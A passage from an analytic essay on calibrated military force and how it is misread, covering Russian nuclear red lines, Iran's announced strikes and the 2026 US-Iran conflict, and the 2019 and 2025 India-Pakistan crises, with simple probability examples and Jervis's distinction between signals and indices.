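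Russia's nuclear restraint has other possible explanations besides bluffing. At the symposium introduced by Trachtenberg, the analyst Matthew Costlow suggested that nuclear use could bring other countries into the war, damage Russia's relations with China, India and Iran, and lead to sanctions severe enough to threaten stability at home. He was struck by how many of these restraints lie largely outside American control. Cole adds that analysts have repeatedly seen no military advantage for Russia in using nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Any of these reasons could weaken if the war changed.

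### Slowed aid against worn-out threats

Russia's threats may have slowed aid and also become less credible with repetition. Suppose a NATO government sees a 50 percent chance that Russia's red lines are bluffs and a 50 percent chance that crossing any one of them carries a 20 percent risk of nuclear use. It then estimates a 10 percent risk from the next crossing. If Ukraine crosses five lines and nothing happens, the government should lower its estimate of the chance that the lines are real to about 25 percent, and of the risk from the next crossing to 4.9 percent. The government in the earlier brinkmanship example, which would accept a risk of up to 5.3 percent, would have refused to cross the first line but would cross the sixth. Ukraine had much more at stake than its allies, and its crossings gave them the evidence that made them bolder.

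The calculation wrongly assumes that all red lines are alike. Allied governments usually began with steps they thought fairly safe, so Russia's restraint after those steps was weak evidence of how it would respond to more dangerous ones. A series of harmless crossings could make these governments overconfident.

Russian officials have continued to threaten nuclear use while admitting that they do not yet have enough reason for it. On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike. NDTV Profit's *Russia's Nuclear Warning* (2026) reports that he also conceded that the war had not created a "direct necessity" for one. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, regards such warnings as part of a campaign to frighten Western governments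 out of supporting Ukraine. It also believes that years of Ukrainian attacks on Russian soil have not made nuclear use more likely, according to Fakti.bg's *Medvedev threatens nuclear weapons again*.

A week after Medvedev's article, Russia's foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, said Russia would stop at nothing if it faced a mortal threat. At about the same time, satellite images suggested that Russia might have deployed its long-delayed Sarmat intercontinental missile, according to Proto Thema's *Ο αρχικατάσκοπος του Πούτιν στέλνει πυρηνικές απειλές στη Δύση*.

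The warnings over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, deserve more weight than Medvedev's. In a diplomatic note, Russia told NATO that it would be ready to use nuclear weapons if the alliance tried to cut the territory off. The Straits Times' *World living through a dangerous moment, says Putin* (2026) reports that Putin said on 1 October that a direct attack would "inevitably and immediately" put the use of all Russia's weapons on the agenda. He promised only that Russia would consider using them. But he was describing a NATO attack on Russian territory, by an enemy he called twice Russia's size. Ukraine's crossing of Russian red lines since 2022 has not tested that threat.

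## Announced retaliation between Iran, Israel and the United States

In an announced strike, the attacker tells its target about the attack beforehand, directly or through a third party, to limit the damage. Russia told Washington about half an hour in advance that it would fire the first Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. Iran has twice given notice that it was about to fire missiles at a base used by American troops.

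Firing shows that the attacker is willing to use force against this opponent, and it lets the attacker's leaders tell their public that they have retaliated. If nobody dies, the opponent's leaders can choose not to respond. Suppose that hitting back would lower the opponent's payoff by 10, while not responding would lower it by 2 if nobody had died and by 15 if twenty soldiers had. If a warning gets those soldiers out of their barracks before the attack, the opponent's best choice changes from hitting back to doing nothing.

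The same warning makes the strike a poor signal of resolve, because a government that would never go further could risk it too. The attacker also depends on the opponent to believe the warning, move its people, and not use the extra time to strike first. Even if the opponent does all this, some risk of deaths remains, and it grows with the number of missiles. If each missile independently had a 2 percent chance of killing someone despite the warning, a salvo of 14 would have a 75 percent chance of killing nobody, while a salvo of 200 would have less than a 2 percent chance.

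### Four Iranian strikes

Between 2020 and 2025, Iran openly attacked American bases or Israel in four episodes. The amount of warning it gave varied a good deal, though analysts often treat the episodes as one pattern.

| Target and date | Warning | Weapons | Harm | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Asad air base, Iraq, January 2020 | To the Iraqi government | 16 missiles | No deaths, about 100 brain injuries | No military reply |
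| Israel, April 2024 | Public threats, and notice to neighbouring states by Iran's account | About 300 drones and missiles | One child badly hurt, light damage to an air base | A small Israeli strike near Isfahan |
| Israel, October 2024 | No clear notice from Iran | About 200 missiles | One Palestinian died, many hits on an air base | Israeli strikes on air defences and missile factories |
| Al Udeid air base, Qatar, June 2025 | To Qatar and the United States | 14 missiles | No casualties | No military reply, and a ceasefire within hours |

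Iran attacked Al Asad after the United States killed Qasem Soleimani, who ran the foreign operations of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military organization. According to the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Retaliation*, Tehran warned Baghdad and probably assumed the Americans would hear of it. American intelligence gave the troops enough time to leave or take shelter in bunkers. President Trump later claimed Iran had also contacted him. Iran's foreign minister said afterwards that his country had "concluded proportionate measures in self-defence", according to The Week's *Iran’s attack on US base in Qatar was a carefully choreographed one* (2025). At home, Iran claimed to have inflicted heavy losses.

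The warning did not prevent all deaths that night. Iranian air defence crews, on alert for an American reply, shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran also did not regard its revenge as complete. The Washington Institute describes a covert campaign to kill American officials involved in Soleimani's death, including Trump, and attacks by allied militias in Iraq. Many of those attacks hit supply convoys operated by Iraqi contractors, which let the militias claim to be fighting the Americans with almost no chance of hurting any.

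In April 2024 Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed a senior general. Iran's foreign minister said Iran had given neighbouring countries and the United States 72 hours' notice of its retaliation, but American officials denied receiving it. When Iran attacked, Israel and its partners shot down almost everything it fired. Six days later Israel damaged an air defence radar near Isfahan, and Iranian officials played down the attack.

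Analysts disagree about what Iran intended. *When miscalculation meets a civilisation-state*, a commentary in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, maintains that Iran sought neither surprise nor mass casualties. The Washington Institute sees no reason to think the attack was symbolic, since a few dozen weapons would have been enough for a show of force and Iran needed a large salvo to get some of them through. It adds that Tehran often tells its enemies what is coming to frighten them. Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion* treats the attack as a break with Iran's earlier restraint. Heavy interception makes the question hard to settle, because the damage would look much the same whether or not Iran meant the attack to fail.

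The October attack hardly counts as an announced strike. Iran was avenging Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, and the public warning a few hours earlier came from Washington, which had detected the preparations. Israel responded by destroying radars that guided Iran's best air defence missiles, including those around Tehran. In April, Hossein Salami, the commander of the Guards, had publicly committed Iran to a reciprocal response to any attack on Iranian people, property or interests, but Iran backed down. According to the Washington Institute, Iran's leaders knew it would be foolish to attack while Israeli aircraft could fly over the country with impunity, and they stepped up the production of highly enriched uranium instead.

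Near the end of the Twelve-Day War, which Israel started in June 2025, American B-2 aircraft dropped 14 bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. Iran replied by firing 14 missiles at the Al Udeid base. The American aircraft usually stationed there had left weeks earlier. Iran's armed forces publicly called the attack "devastating and powerful", but three Iranian officials told the New York Times, according to TRT Español, that Iran needed a symbolic blow that would leave everyone a way out. Trump thanked Iran for the warning and said it had prevented any deaths.

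The officials described their own intentions after the danger had passed. But the number of missiles, the hardened target and the advance notice all support their account without relying on anyone's word about motives. Iran behaved quite differently towards Israel in the same war, firing more than 500 ballistic missiles and killing about 30 people.

The two strikes on American bases fit the definition well and drew no military reply, while the two on Israel fit it poorly and drew military replies. This matches the theory's prediction, but four cases cannot show that the warnings caused the difference. The United States is also far away and had less reason to continue than Israel, which was fighting Iran's allies on its own borders.

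Middle East Forum's *Qatar’s Missile Strike Was a ‘Performative Attack’* predicted that Iran's strike on Al Udeid would mark "the fever breaking" and a return to quiet diplomacy, but the ceasefire that followed lasted eight months.

### The warnings before the 2026 war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. In the preceding days, Iranian commanders had repeatedly said they would respond ferociously and hit American bases across the region. The Irish Times' *The US has been caught off guard* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards also held a naval exercise in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed, and said they were ready to close it. Gulf governments urged Trump to negotiate and warned him about the energy markets.

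Iran carried out much of what it had threatened. *Iran's War Strategy*, by the Washington research group CSIS, reports that Iran hit nine countries in less than 24 hours and that the war had drawn in 14 by 5 March. In roughly the first ten days, Iran launched more than 750 missiles and 2,000 drones, according to Israeli figures cited by the Stimson Center, another American research group. Iran aimed only about 180 of these at Israel, while the United Arab Emirates alone faced more than 1,600. A drone strike on a port in Kuwait killed six American soldiers.

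Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, said he could not say "that we anticipated, necessarily, that's exactly how they would react", although his department had known it was possible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* argues that American analysts had predicted much of what happened, but that the people who decided on the war made little use of the analysts' work.

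Hegseth also called the Iranian attacks reckless flailing. The Stimson Center interprets them as an example of Schelling's manipulation of shared risk. Iran first struck bases, then airports, ports and hotels, and then refineries and gas plants, so that frightened Gulf governments and rising energy prices would push Washington to stop. European gas futures rose 76 percent in a week. In mid-March, Iran had still not struck Saudi Arabia's main oil processing plant and had reportedly laid only about a dozen of its thousands of mines in the strait, so CSIS goes too far in calling the attacks "unbridled escalation". The Stimson Center interpreted the few mines as a demonstration of what Iran could do later. Even at its most violent, Iran seems to have held some options in reserve as threats, but it no longer tried to make its attacks easy to ignore.

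### Did earlier restraint invite the war?

One popular explanation is that Iran's careful retaliation led its enemies to expect more of the same. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran held back in 2024 and 2025 to keep its options open and to study Israeli and American missile defences, and that some observers interpreted this as weakness. The Tehran Times commentary made a similar complaint in January 2026, that Israel had mistaken Iran's avoidance of direct confrontation for fear. An Iranian newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the commentary appeared before the war and so did not rely on hindsight.

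There is also evidence that informed Americans expected restraint. In June 2025 the Washington Institute called fears of an all-out war with Iran overstated, and thought the Trump administration's willingness to carry out limited airstrikes suggested that it agreed. This analysis described Iran's past behaviour accurately, but it would have been a mistake to assume that Iran would behave the same way when its government was in danger.

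Suppose Washington saw a 50 percent chance that Iran would attack the whole region if its government's survival were at stake. If officials thought such a state would also respond without restraint in 40 percent of smaller clashes, four restrained replies should lower their estimate to about 11 percent. But such a state might be careful in every small clash. In that case the four replies would not be evidence of what it would do in a war for survival, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent. Iran made all four strikes when its government was not in immediate danger of falling.

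Another explanation is that American and Israeli aims had changed. Before the war, the Middle East Institute described a view circulating in Tehran that Washington wanted to limit uranium enrichment, then dismantle Iran's missiles, then roll back its regional allies, and finally leave Iran permanently weak. Commentators there also thought Israel saw the American build-up as the start of a campaign lasting several weeks. After the opening strikes killed Khamenei, Iranian leaders could hardly treat the attack as another round of limited conflict.

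The attackers may also simply have seen an opportunity. Israel had destroyed important air defence radars in October 2024 and flown over Iran for twelve days in June 2025. Nationwide protests in late 2025 and early 2026, which the security forces brutally suppressed, may have made the government look fragile.

These explanations are not equally good at accounting for different parts of what happened.

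| Explanation | The decision to attack | The scale of Iran's reply | Washington's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents had learned to expect restraint | They thought the reply would be bearable | Explains it only if Iran had decided that restraint did not deter | They expected another limited reply |
| American and Israeli aims had widened | They wanted more than limits on enrichment | Iran's leaders were fighting for survival | Leaves it unexplained, unless officials misjudged how Iran would see those aims |
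| Iran's defences had weakened | Attacking had become less dangerous | Leaves it unexplained | Explains it only if officials thought Iran's missiles and drones were weak too |

The change in aims best explains the scale of Iran's reply, since Iran would have had reason to hit back hard in a war for survival even if nobody had misread its earlier strikes. Washington could plausibly have been surprised because it expected restraint, but it may have misjudged Iran's abilities more than its will. Kate Bondar of CSIS told The Irish Times that American planners seemed to have underestimated the threat from Iran's drones, apparently assuming that such attacks were unique to the war in Ukraine. Hegseth's remark fits either mistake. American planning papers from February 2026 might show which one was made, but they are not public.

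The columnist Sali (2026) adds in *Iran does not fight to win, but to endure* that Iran had divided the Guards into 31 provincial commands and prepared their orders in case the supreme leader died. If so, some of the attacks in the first days may have followed old instructions, and Washington could have learned little from those attacks about what Iran's surviving leaders wanted at that moment.

The Stimson Center also claims that the telegraphed attack of April 2024 gained Iran nothing, because its enemies struck again, and that Iranian leaders concluded that only unbearable harm deters. The earlier exchanges give little support to that conclusion, though Iranian leaders may well believe it. Iran hit Israel harder in October 2024 than in April, and Israel also hit back harder. Iran killed about 30 people in Israel in June 2025, and Israel attacked again eight months later. Stronger retaliation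 might have brought on the larger war sooner.

### Limited strikes return

A ceasefire in April 2026 paused the fighting, and both governments gradually went back to smaller attacks. These attacks differed from the one on Al Udeid because neither side is known to have warned the other beforehand. Officials publicly called the strikes defensive, a warning, or a response to something the other side had done, so that their opponent would see them as small.

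| Date in 2026 | What happened | How the attacker's side described it |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | The United States struck Iranian radars and air defences | A limited warning |
| Late June | After a drone hit a container ship, the United States struck missile, drone and radar sites | An answer to a breach of the ceasefire |
| 28 July | Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Jordan | Pre-emption, according to officials speaking privately |
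| Early November | The United States struck Qeshm, an Iranian island in the Strait of Hormuz, several times | "Minor strikes" and defensive measures |
| 17 November | Iran said it had attacked a radar at an air base in Bahrain | An answer to American drones in its airspace |
| 17 November | American jets struck a missile site on Qeshm | Self-defence |

In *Limited Strikes, Larger Signal*, Raufoglu reported the American account of the first of these strikes. Later that month the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding, and they were observing a 60-day ceasefire when an Iranian drone hit the container ship Ever Lovely on 25 June. American strikes followed, and Iranian state media reported attacks on American sites in the Gulf. By 28 June both sides had agreed to "stand down for now", according to an American official quoted in D'Urso's *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after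 New Round of Airstrikes* (2026). All 21 people on the ship were safe, which probably made the halt easier.

The halt did not last because the two governments still disagreed about who controlled the strait. Iran wanted ships to use a route it supervised. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in an interview reported by Egypt Independent that a rival route backed by Oman and the United States was a red line, and that Iran had hit three commercial ships for this reason. A small exchange of fire could show how strongly each side felt about the route without bringing them closer to agreement. In July the United States reimposed a naval blockade on Iranian ports, and Iranian authorities said American forces had attacked 95 places in ten days.

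The July attack on the bases in Jordan differed from the announced retaliation at Al Udeid. Bezhan, in *Does Iran's Attack On Jordan Mark A Shift In Military Strategy?*, noted that it was apparently the first time in the war that Iran had started an exchange with American forces. American commanders called it an "attempted surprise attack" (Fortune, 2026). Iranian officials privately said they had intelligence that an American attack was being prepared. Parsi, in *Why Did Iran Launch a Surprise Attack on U.S. Bases in Jordan?*, suggests that Iran also wanted Washington to stop assuming that the United States would always strike first. He thinks the informal pause then in force suited Washington better than Tehran, because it lowered oil prices while most of the sanctions and military pressure on Iran remained. He points out that Iran risked provoking the escalation it wanted to prevent. The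 United States responded with strikes on several cities in southern Iran.

It did not restart the full-scale war, although Iran had killed American troops in Jordan that month, which Fortune describes as Trump's red line for restarting it. Another truce followed in August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) notes that two major diplomatic efforts since February had brought pauses but no lasting agreement.

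Some of the complaints about misread restraint now concerned Iran's reading of the United States. The Israeli analyst Danny Citrinowicz wrote that Tehran saw Washington's pause in attacks as "strategic weakness rather than restraint", according to Egypt Independent. Israeli intelligence later reported that many Iranian leaders believed they had the upper hand and that American voters would not support a long campaign. Both assessments come from Israel, whose government was pressing for a wider war, and both describe Iranian leaders' thinking, which outsiders cannot observe. However, an Iranian diplomat told the Wall Street Journal that his government was prepared to exploit Trump's political weakness before the midterm elections.

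### The strait in November and early December

Iran attacked more ships in October than in any earlier month, and late that month the United States decided to respond more forcefully. On 10 November, Trump was saying that Iran was finished militarily while tankers were coming under attack almost daily, according to The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* A few days earlier, he had called the latest American raids "minor strikes", according to Euronews' *US launches new targeted strikes on Iran* (2026).

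Each side presented its attack on 17 November as a response. The Guards said they had hit the radar in Bahrain because American drones kept entering Iranian airspace. An American official said the raid on Qeshm was a response to Iranian aggression. Arab News' *US warplanes struck Iran missile site on Qeshm Island* also quotes an Iranian official as saying the raid damaged no homes, businesses or infrastructure. By minimizing the damage, he made it easier for his own government not to escalate. But Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator, warned the same day that Iran would hit civilian infrastructure near American and Israeli bases if Washington attacked such targets, according to Hindustan Times' *US fighter jets strike missile launch site on Iran’s Qeshm Island*. He openly named a threshold, and did so more clearly than Iran could have with another drone.

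The fighting then grew more intense than at any time since the summer. Swan, Schmitt and Bergman report in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates* that Iran hit at least 15 commercial ships in the second half of November and destroyed the radar of an air defence battery in Bahrain. The United States lost eight large drones that month. In the ten days to early December, American aircraft struck missile sites along the strait almost every other day. Officials told the reporters that the strikes had not slowed Iran's attacks on shipping.

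These strikes were failing to coerce Iran, though they may have had other uses, such as destroying launchers that could have fired at tankers. Iranian officials said privately that they could not sink American warships and did not want to restart an all-out war, which suggests that fear of a larger war was still restraining them. The frequent small strikes may have added little to that fear.

The Pentagon has not announced how often it has bombed Iran or how many drones it has lost since late October. This resembles the silence about Soviet pilots in the Korean War, which made it easier for Washington and Moscow to avoid a wider war. But a spokesman cited the safety of operations, and the administration also faced an election in November, so the silence is weak evidence that Washington was trying to reassure Tehran. Meanwhile, Iran was announcing many of its own attacks.

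At the start of December, it was unclear how long the remaining limits would hold. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's caretaker prime minister, sought American permission to strike Iran, but the Trump administration discouraged him, according to PBS News' *AP report* (2026). His most aggressive plan would have destroyed much of Iran's energy infrastructure. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 278* reports that General Ali Abdollahi responded to talk of such attacks by threatening infrastructure across the region. Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to revive negotiations after months of deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

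Trump had not decided whether to launch another offensive. According to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu pushing Trump to approve military op* (2026), one of his advisers thought he was more likely to do so than Iran believed, because he could not bear to be called a loser. On 3 December, Trump said that Israeli strikes would "certainly make sense" once Israel had a new government. Republic World's *Resuming Israeli Strikes on Iran After New Govt Forms* adds that he had reportedly put off his own decision until the new year.

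Trump may have weakened Iran's restraint by linking the next attack to a political date, because a government that expects a major attack in January has less reason to hold back in December. Azizi had warned in October that Iran might strike first if it feared an American attack (*How the War in Iran Could Escalate*, 2026).

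## How calibrated force is misread

A government that uses limited force usually wants its opponent to understand that it will go further if the opponent refuses its demands and stop if the opponent complies. The opponent can misread this message in two ways. It may take the strike as the start of a larger attack that will come however it responds, or as proof that the attacker will go no further however it responds. Hanoi saw the American bombing pauses as threats, while some of Iran's enemies apparently saw its restraint as weakness.

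### Signals and indices

The American political scientist Robert Jervis drew a distinction that helps explain both errors. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, his book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) separated signals, which a government can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are too costly or too much a part of the government's basic character to fake easily. Later writers use "signal" more broadly, and their "costly signal" is close to Jervis's index. A statement that an attack is over is a signal in his sense, since a government planning a second attack could say the same. The position of its army is an index, because an army far from the border can't cross it the next day.

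An index still needs interpretation. Suppose an attacker spares its enemy's air defences to show restraint and loses three aircraft as a result. The losses are fairly good evidence of restraint, because an attacker planning a long campaign would probably have destroyed the defences first. But the defenders may attribute the losses to their own skill and conclude that the attacker is weak.

### One strike, two policies

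Two governments can also reason correctly from the same strike and do opposite things. Suppose country A bombs nine militant camps in country B and no military targets. B thinks A would choose such targets 80 percent of the time if its aims were limited, and 40 percent of the time, to look harmless, if it were planning a larger attack. The strike therefore halves B's estimate of the odds that a larger attack is coming.

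B loses 10 if it hits back at once. If it waits, it loses 2 if A stops there and 30 if a larger attack follows. Waiting is better as long as B puts the chance of a larger attack below about 29 percent.

| B's estimate before the strike | After the strike | Average loss from waiting | Loss from hitting back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 5.1 | 10 | Wait |
| 70% | 54% | 17.1 | 10 | Hit back |

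Both versions of B became less worried, as A intended. The suspicious version would need to see three such strikes before waiting became the better choice. But it hits back after the first, and A's reply may then look like the larger attack that B expected.

B may be even more suspicious and assume that a scheming A would begin with harmless targets as often as a restrained A would. B then learns nothing from the strike, and its estimate stays at 70 percent. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, calls this kind of assumption an inherent bad faith model, in which a government sees malign intent even in an opponent's cautious acts.

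The trusting B can also make a mistake if it stops preparing. It is right to wait, but there is still a one in nine chance of a larger attack, and B will suffer more from that attack if it is unprepared.

### Restraint that only the attacker can see

Attackers tend to overestimate how obvious their restraint is to the opponent. When an attacker considers 50 targets and hits nine, its opponent sees the nine strikes but not the decision to spare the other 41. Jervis argued in a later book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), that governments which think of themselves as peaceful often fail to notice that they frighten others, and then assume that the other side's hostility must be deliberate. An attacker that thinks this way will be surprised by retaliation and call it unprovoked.

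The damage from an attack can make the attacker seem more or less aggressive than it meant to be. A missile meant for an empty hangar may kill a barracks full of soldiers and cause alarm, or a heavy attack may mostly miss and cause complacency. Officials in the same government also say different things, so an opponent can usually find one whose words confirm what it already believes. And leaders must satisfy their own public. A leader who tells voters that he has taught the enemy a lesson is trying to convince them that the matter is over, but the enemy hears him too and may conclude that more attacks are coming.

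India and Pakistan offer the best recent test of these ideas. Both have nuclear weapons and claim the whole of Kashmir, and they have exchanged limited strikes in two crises.

### Balakot, 2019

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed a militant group based in Pakistan. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India said was a training camp near Balakot, which the Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* describes as "undisputed Pakistani territory". Indian officials called the raid non-military because it had spared Pakistan's armed forces.

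The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs on open ground near Indian military positions in Kashmir. Pakistan said it had missed on purpose, to show what it could do. India said Pakistan had tried to hit the positions and failed. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, whom it returned two days later. Indian air defences shot down an Indian helicopter by mistake.

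Neither India nor Pakistan could prove what it had intended. Critics accused the Indian air force of exaggerating the damage at Balakot, and a bomb that lands in an empty field looks the same whether the pilot chose the field or missed the base beside it. Both sides claimed victory, which made it easier to stop fighting but also gave each reason to think it could safely use somewhat more force next time.

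### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the attack. Pakistan denied it and called the attack a "false flag" operation that India had staged to justify a war.

India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir shortly after 1 am on 7 May. At 1:44 am India's Ministry of Defence published *OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025), which described the strikes as "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said India had targeted no Pakistani military facilities. India says it also used a hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations to tell Pakistan it was ready to stop.

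India's strikes also sent a second message that partly undercut the first. Two of the targets, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were cities in Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland, where India had not attacked since the war of 1971. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), Christopher Clary thinks India chose them to show that no place in Pakistan was safe. India thus limited the kind of target it struck but widened the area. Its foreign secretary also said India had acted "both to deter and to pre-empt" further attacks (Embassy of India in Bern, 2025), and the claim to pre-empt left unclear when India would stop.

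For Pakistan, the crisis began with these strikes, not with the killings at Pahalgam. Officials in Islamabad called the strikes an act of war, and Pakistan said they had killed 40 civilians, including 15 children. India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. Clary doubts the Indian figure because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had been emptying the places India was likely to hit.

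Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft that night, and Clary finds supporting evidence for up to four. He suggests that India may have lost them partly because it did not attack Pakistan's air defences. If so, the losses were evidence of India's restraint, but Pakistan presented them as a victory.

The range of targets then widened each night. The figures for Pakistan's attacks in the middle two rows come from India, and Pakistan denied carrying them out. The count of 36 locations appears in the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*.

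| Period | India attacked | Pakistan attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Early on 7 May | Nine sites it linked to militants | Indian aircraft |
| Night of 7–8 May and next morning | Air defence radars, including one at Lahore | Military targets in 15 places, with drones and missiles |
| Night of 8–9 May | Four air defence sites | 36 locations, mainly with drones |
| Night of 9–10 May | At least 11 military sites, most of them airbases | Airbases (15 by its own count), with drones and ballistic missiles |

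India thought its response was proportionate. In the Press Information Bureau's *PAKISTAN’S BID TO ESCALATE NEGATED* (2025), it recalled its warning that an attack on Indian military targets would bring a response, and it described the radar strikes of 8 May as matching Pakistan's attack in kind and intensity. But Pakistan had denied the drone attack that provoked the strikes, so the Pakistani public saw them as new aggression. A Pakistani military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed India's account could object that drones over small Indian cities did not justify strikes on Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities.

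Washington and Moscow both kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea. In 2025, Pakistan was silent while India publicized everything, which made each Indian response look like an opening attack.

Each destroyed radar made a larger Indian attack easier, so by 9 May even a Pakistani officer who believed India's stated limits had less reason to rely on them.

### The strike on Nur Khan

Early on 10 May, Indian missiles hit Nur Khan, an airbase beside Rawalpindi and close to the capital. The organization that plans the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons has its offices a little over a kilometre away. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti said afterwards that India had wanted to "convey some message" by striking where it would hurt.

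Indians disagree about what the message was. One former officer told McClafferty that the closeness to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Others insisted that India did not intend to threaten nuclear facilities. Pakistani planners could have seen a rehearsal for an attack on their nuclear command. Pakistan's signals were no clearer. Its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, and about three hours later the defence minister said nobody had scheduled one.

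Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters in an interview carried by BusinessWorld that India's strike on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate". But Pakistan had probably already decided to escalate. A Pakistani military spokesman had promised on the evening of 9 May that India would get its answer, and Indian press reports say a Pakistani ballistic missile was intercepted about two hours before the strike.

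### Misreading or refusal

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries and concluded that clashing perceptions drove the escalation more than objective conditions did. Her interviews are convincing evidence that the two sides describe the escalation differently. They are weaker evidence of what the leaders believed at the time, because the interviewees did not make the decisions and spoke after both governments had settled on a public account of events.

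Pakistan may also have understood India's offer, and believed its claims of restraint, but still rejected the terms. India was proposing to stop after striking last. Accepting would have meant that India could punish Pakistan for any future attack in Kashmir without expecting missile strikes in return. Clary's account partly supports this reading, because he thinks Pakistani leaders judged that shooting down aircraft had not been enough to restore deterrence.

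Both sides also respected limits that were easy to check. No crewed aircraft is known to have crossed into the other's airspace, and their armies exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir. India did not assemble its army for an invasion, a step that McClafferty's sources regard as one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines. Pakistan's own restraint would be hard to explain if it had believed the first strikes were the start of a general war. Alarm seems to have been real but partial, and strongest around Nur Khan.

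### Rival accounts of the ceasefire

The fighting stopped on the afternoon of 10 May, and the governments disagree about why.

India says the two armies arranged the ceasefire between themselves. Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned at 9:15 am Indian time, but his Indian counterpart did not take the call, officially because he was in a meeting. They spoke at 1:15 pm and reached an agreement at 3:30 pm. President Trump announced the ceasefire at 5:25 pm, before India did, and credited "a long night of talks mediated by the United States". He later said he had used trade as an inducement, which India denies. Pakistan thanked Washington. When an Indian MP asked about international pressure, the government repeated that its actions had been measured and non-escalatory, according to The Week's *Operation Sindoor India's actions were measured non-escalatory govt tells Parliament*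 (2025).

Clary's chronology gives both accounts some support. Secretary of State Marco Rubio apparently obtained the Pakistani army chief's agreement by telephone that morning, and the order to stop firing was then arranged over the hotline. Pakistan agreed before it could have known how much damage its missiles had done, so the results of the last exchange can hardly have persuaded it that it had won.

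Each side nevertheless drew a flattering lesson. Prime Minister Narendra Modi declared a "new normal" in which India would answer terrorism with force and ignore "nuclear blackmail". Many Indians think Pakistan backed down because India had shown it was more willing to escalate. Pakistan claims that its reply denied India the freedom to use force this way. These accounts cannot both be right, and a government that was alarmed during the crisis may have become complacent after it. One of McClafferty's interviewees expects the next confrontation to start at the level of escalation this one had reached when it ended.

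### What experiments suggest

Experiments support the idea that much of a signal's meaning comes from what the receiver already believes. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) studied how Americans interpreted signals about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. People accepted information that suited their existing beliefs and discounted the rest, so those who least needed reassurance were the most likely to be reassured. In terms of the earlier example, the B that started at 20 percent moved and the B that started at 70 percent barely did. A costly signal can therefore widen the disagreement between two audiences.

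The mobilization experiment in *Quick on the Draw* suggests that people are also more easily alarmed than reassured. Quek's players ignored how much senders had paid, which is closer to the error of complacency.

Force can also provoke an opponent who has understood it. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that attempts at coercion can make their target more determined, and weaker evidence that honour, vengeance and concern for reputation explain this effect. Gottfried and Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, found that aggressive rhetoric by a foreign leader raised the approval a president could expect from fighting and lowered the value of a compromise. Modi's speech was meant for Indians, but speeches like it could make restraint politically harder for a Pakistani government.

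These studies are mostly of the American public, and cabinets have better intelligence and more to lose. War games put experienced officials under more realistic pressure, but the games are few and hard to compare. Even for Proud Prophet, the 1983 Pentagon game, it is unclear whether the Soviet team misread the American limits or chose to ignore them.

### Hotlines, warnings, mediators and lists

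A hotline helps most when both governments already want to stop. In 2025, an Indian and a Pakistani general used one to set an exact time for the ceasefire. But the hotline could not make India's assurance on 7 May believable, because a message sent over it is what Jervis calls a signal, and a government trying to deceive would send the same message. In some earlier crises, each side avoided the hotline because it feared the other would use it to mislead. A hotline also depends on someone answering, and on 10 May more than six hours passed between Pakistan's first recorded call and the agreement.

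Prior notice is harder to fake, since an attacker that wants surprise loses it by giving notice. Iran's warnings before its strikes on American bases saved lives. India, by contrast, sent its message about the nine targets of 7 May after the attack had begun. An earlier message would have put Pakistan's air defences on alert, adding to the risk that India's aircraft already faced in flying past them. Giving notice is easier for an attacker that uses missiles and is willing to let the people at the target escape.

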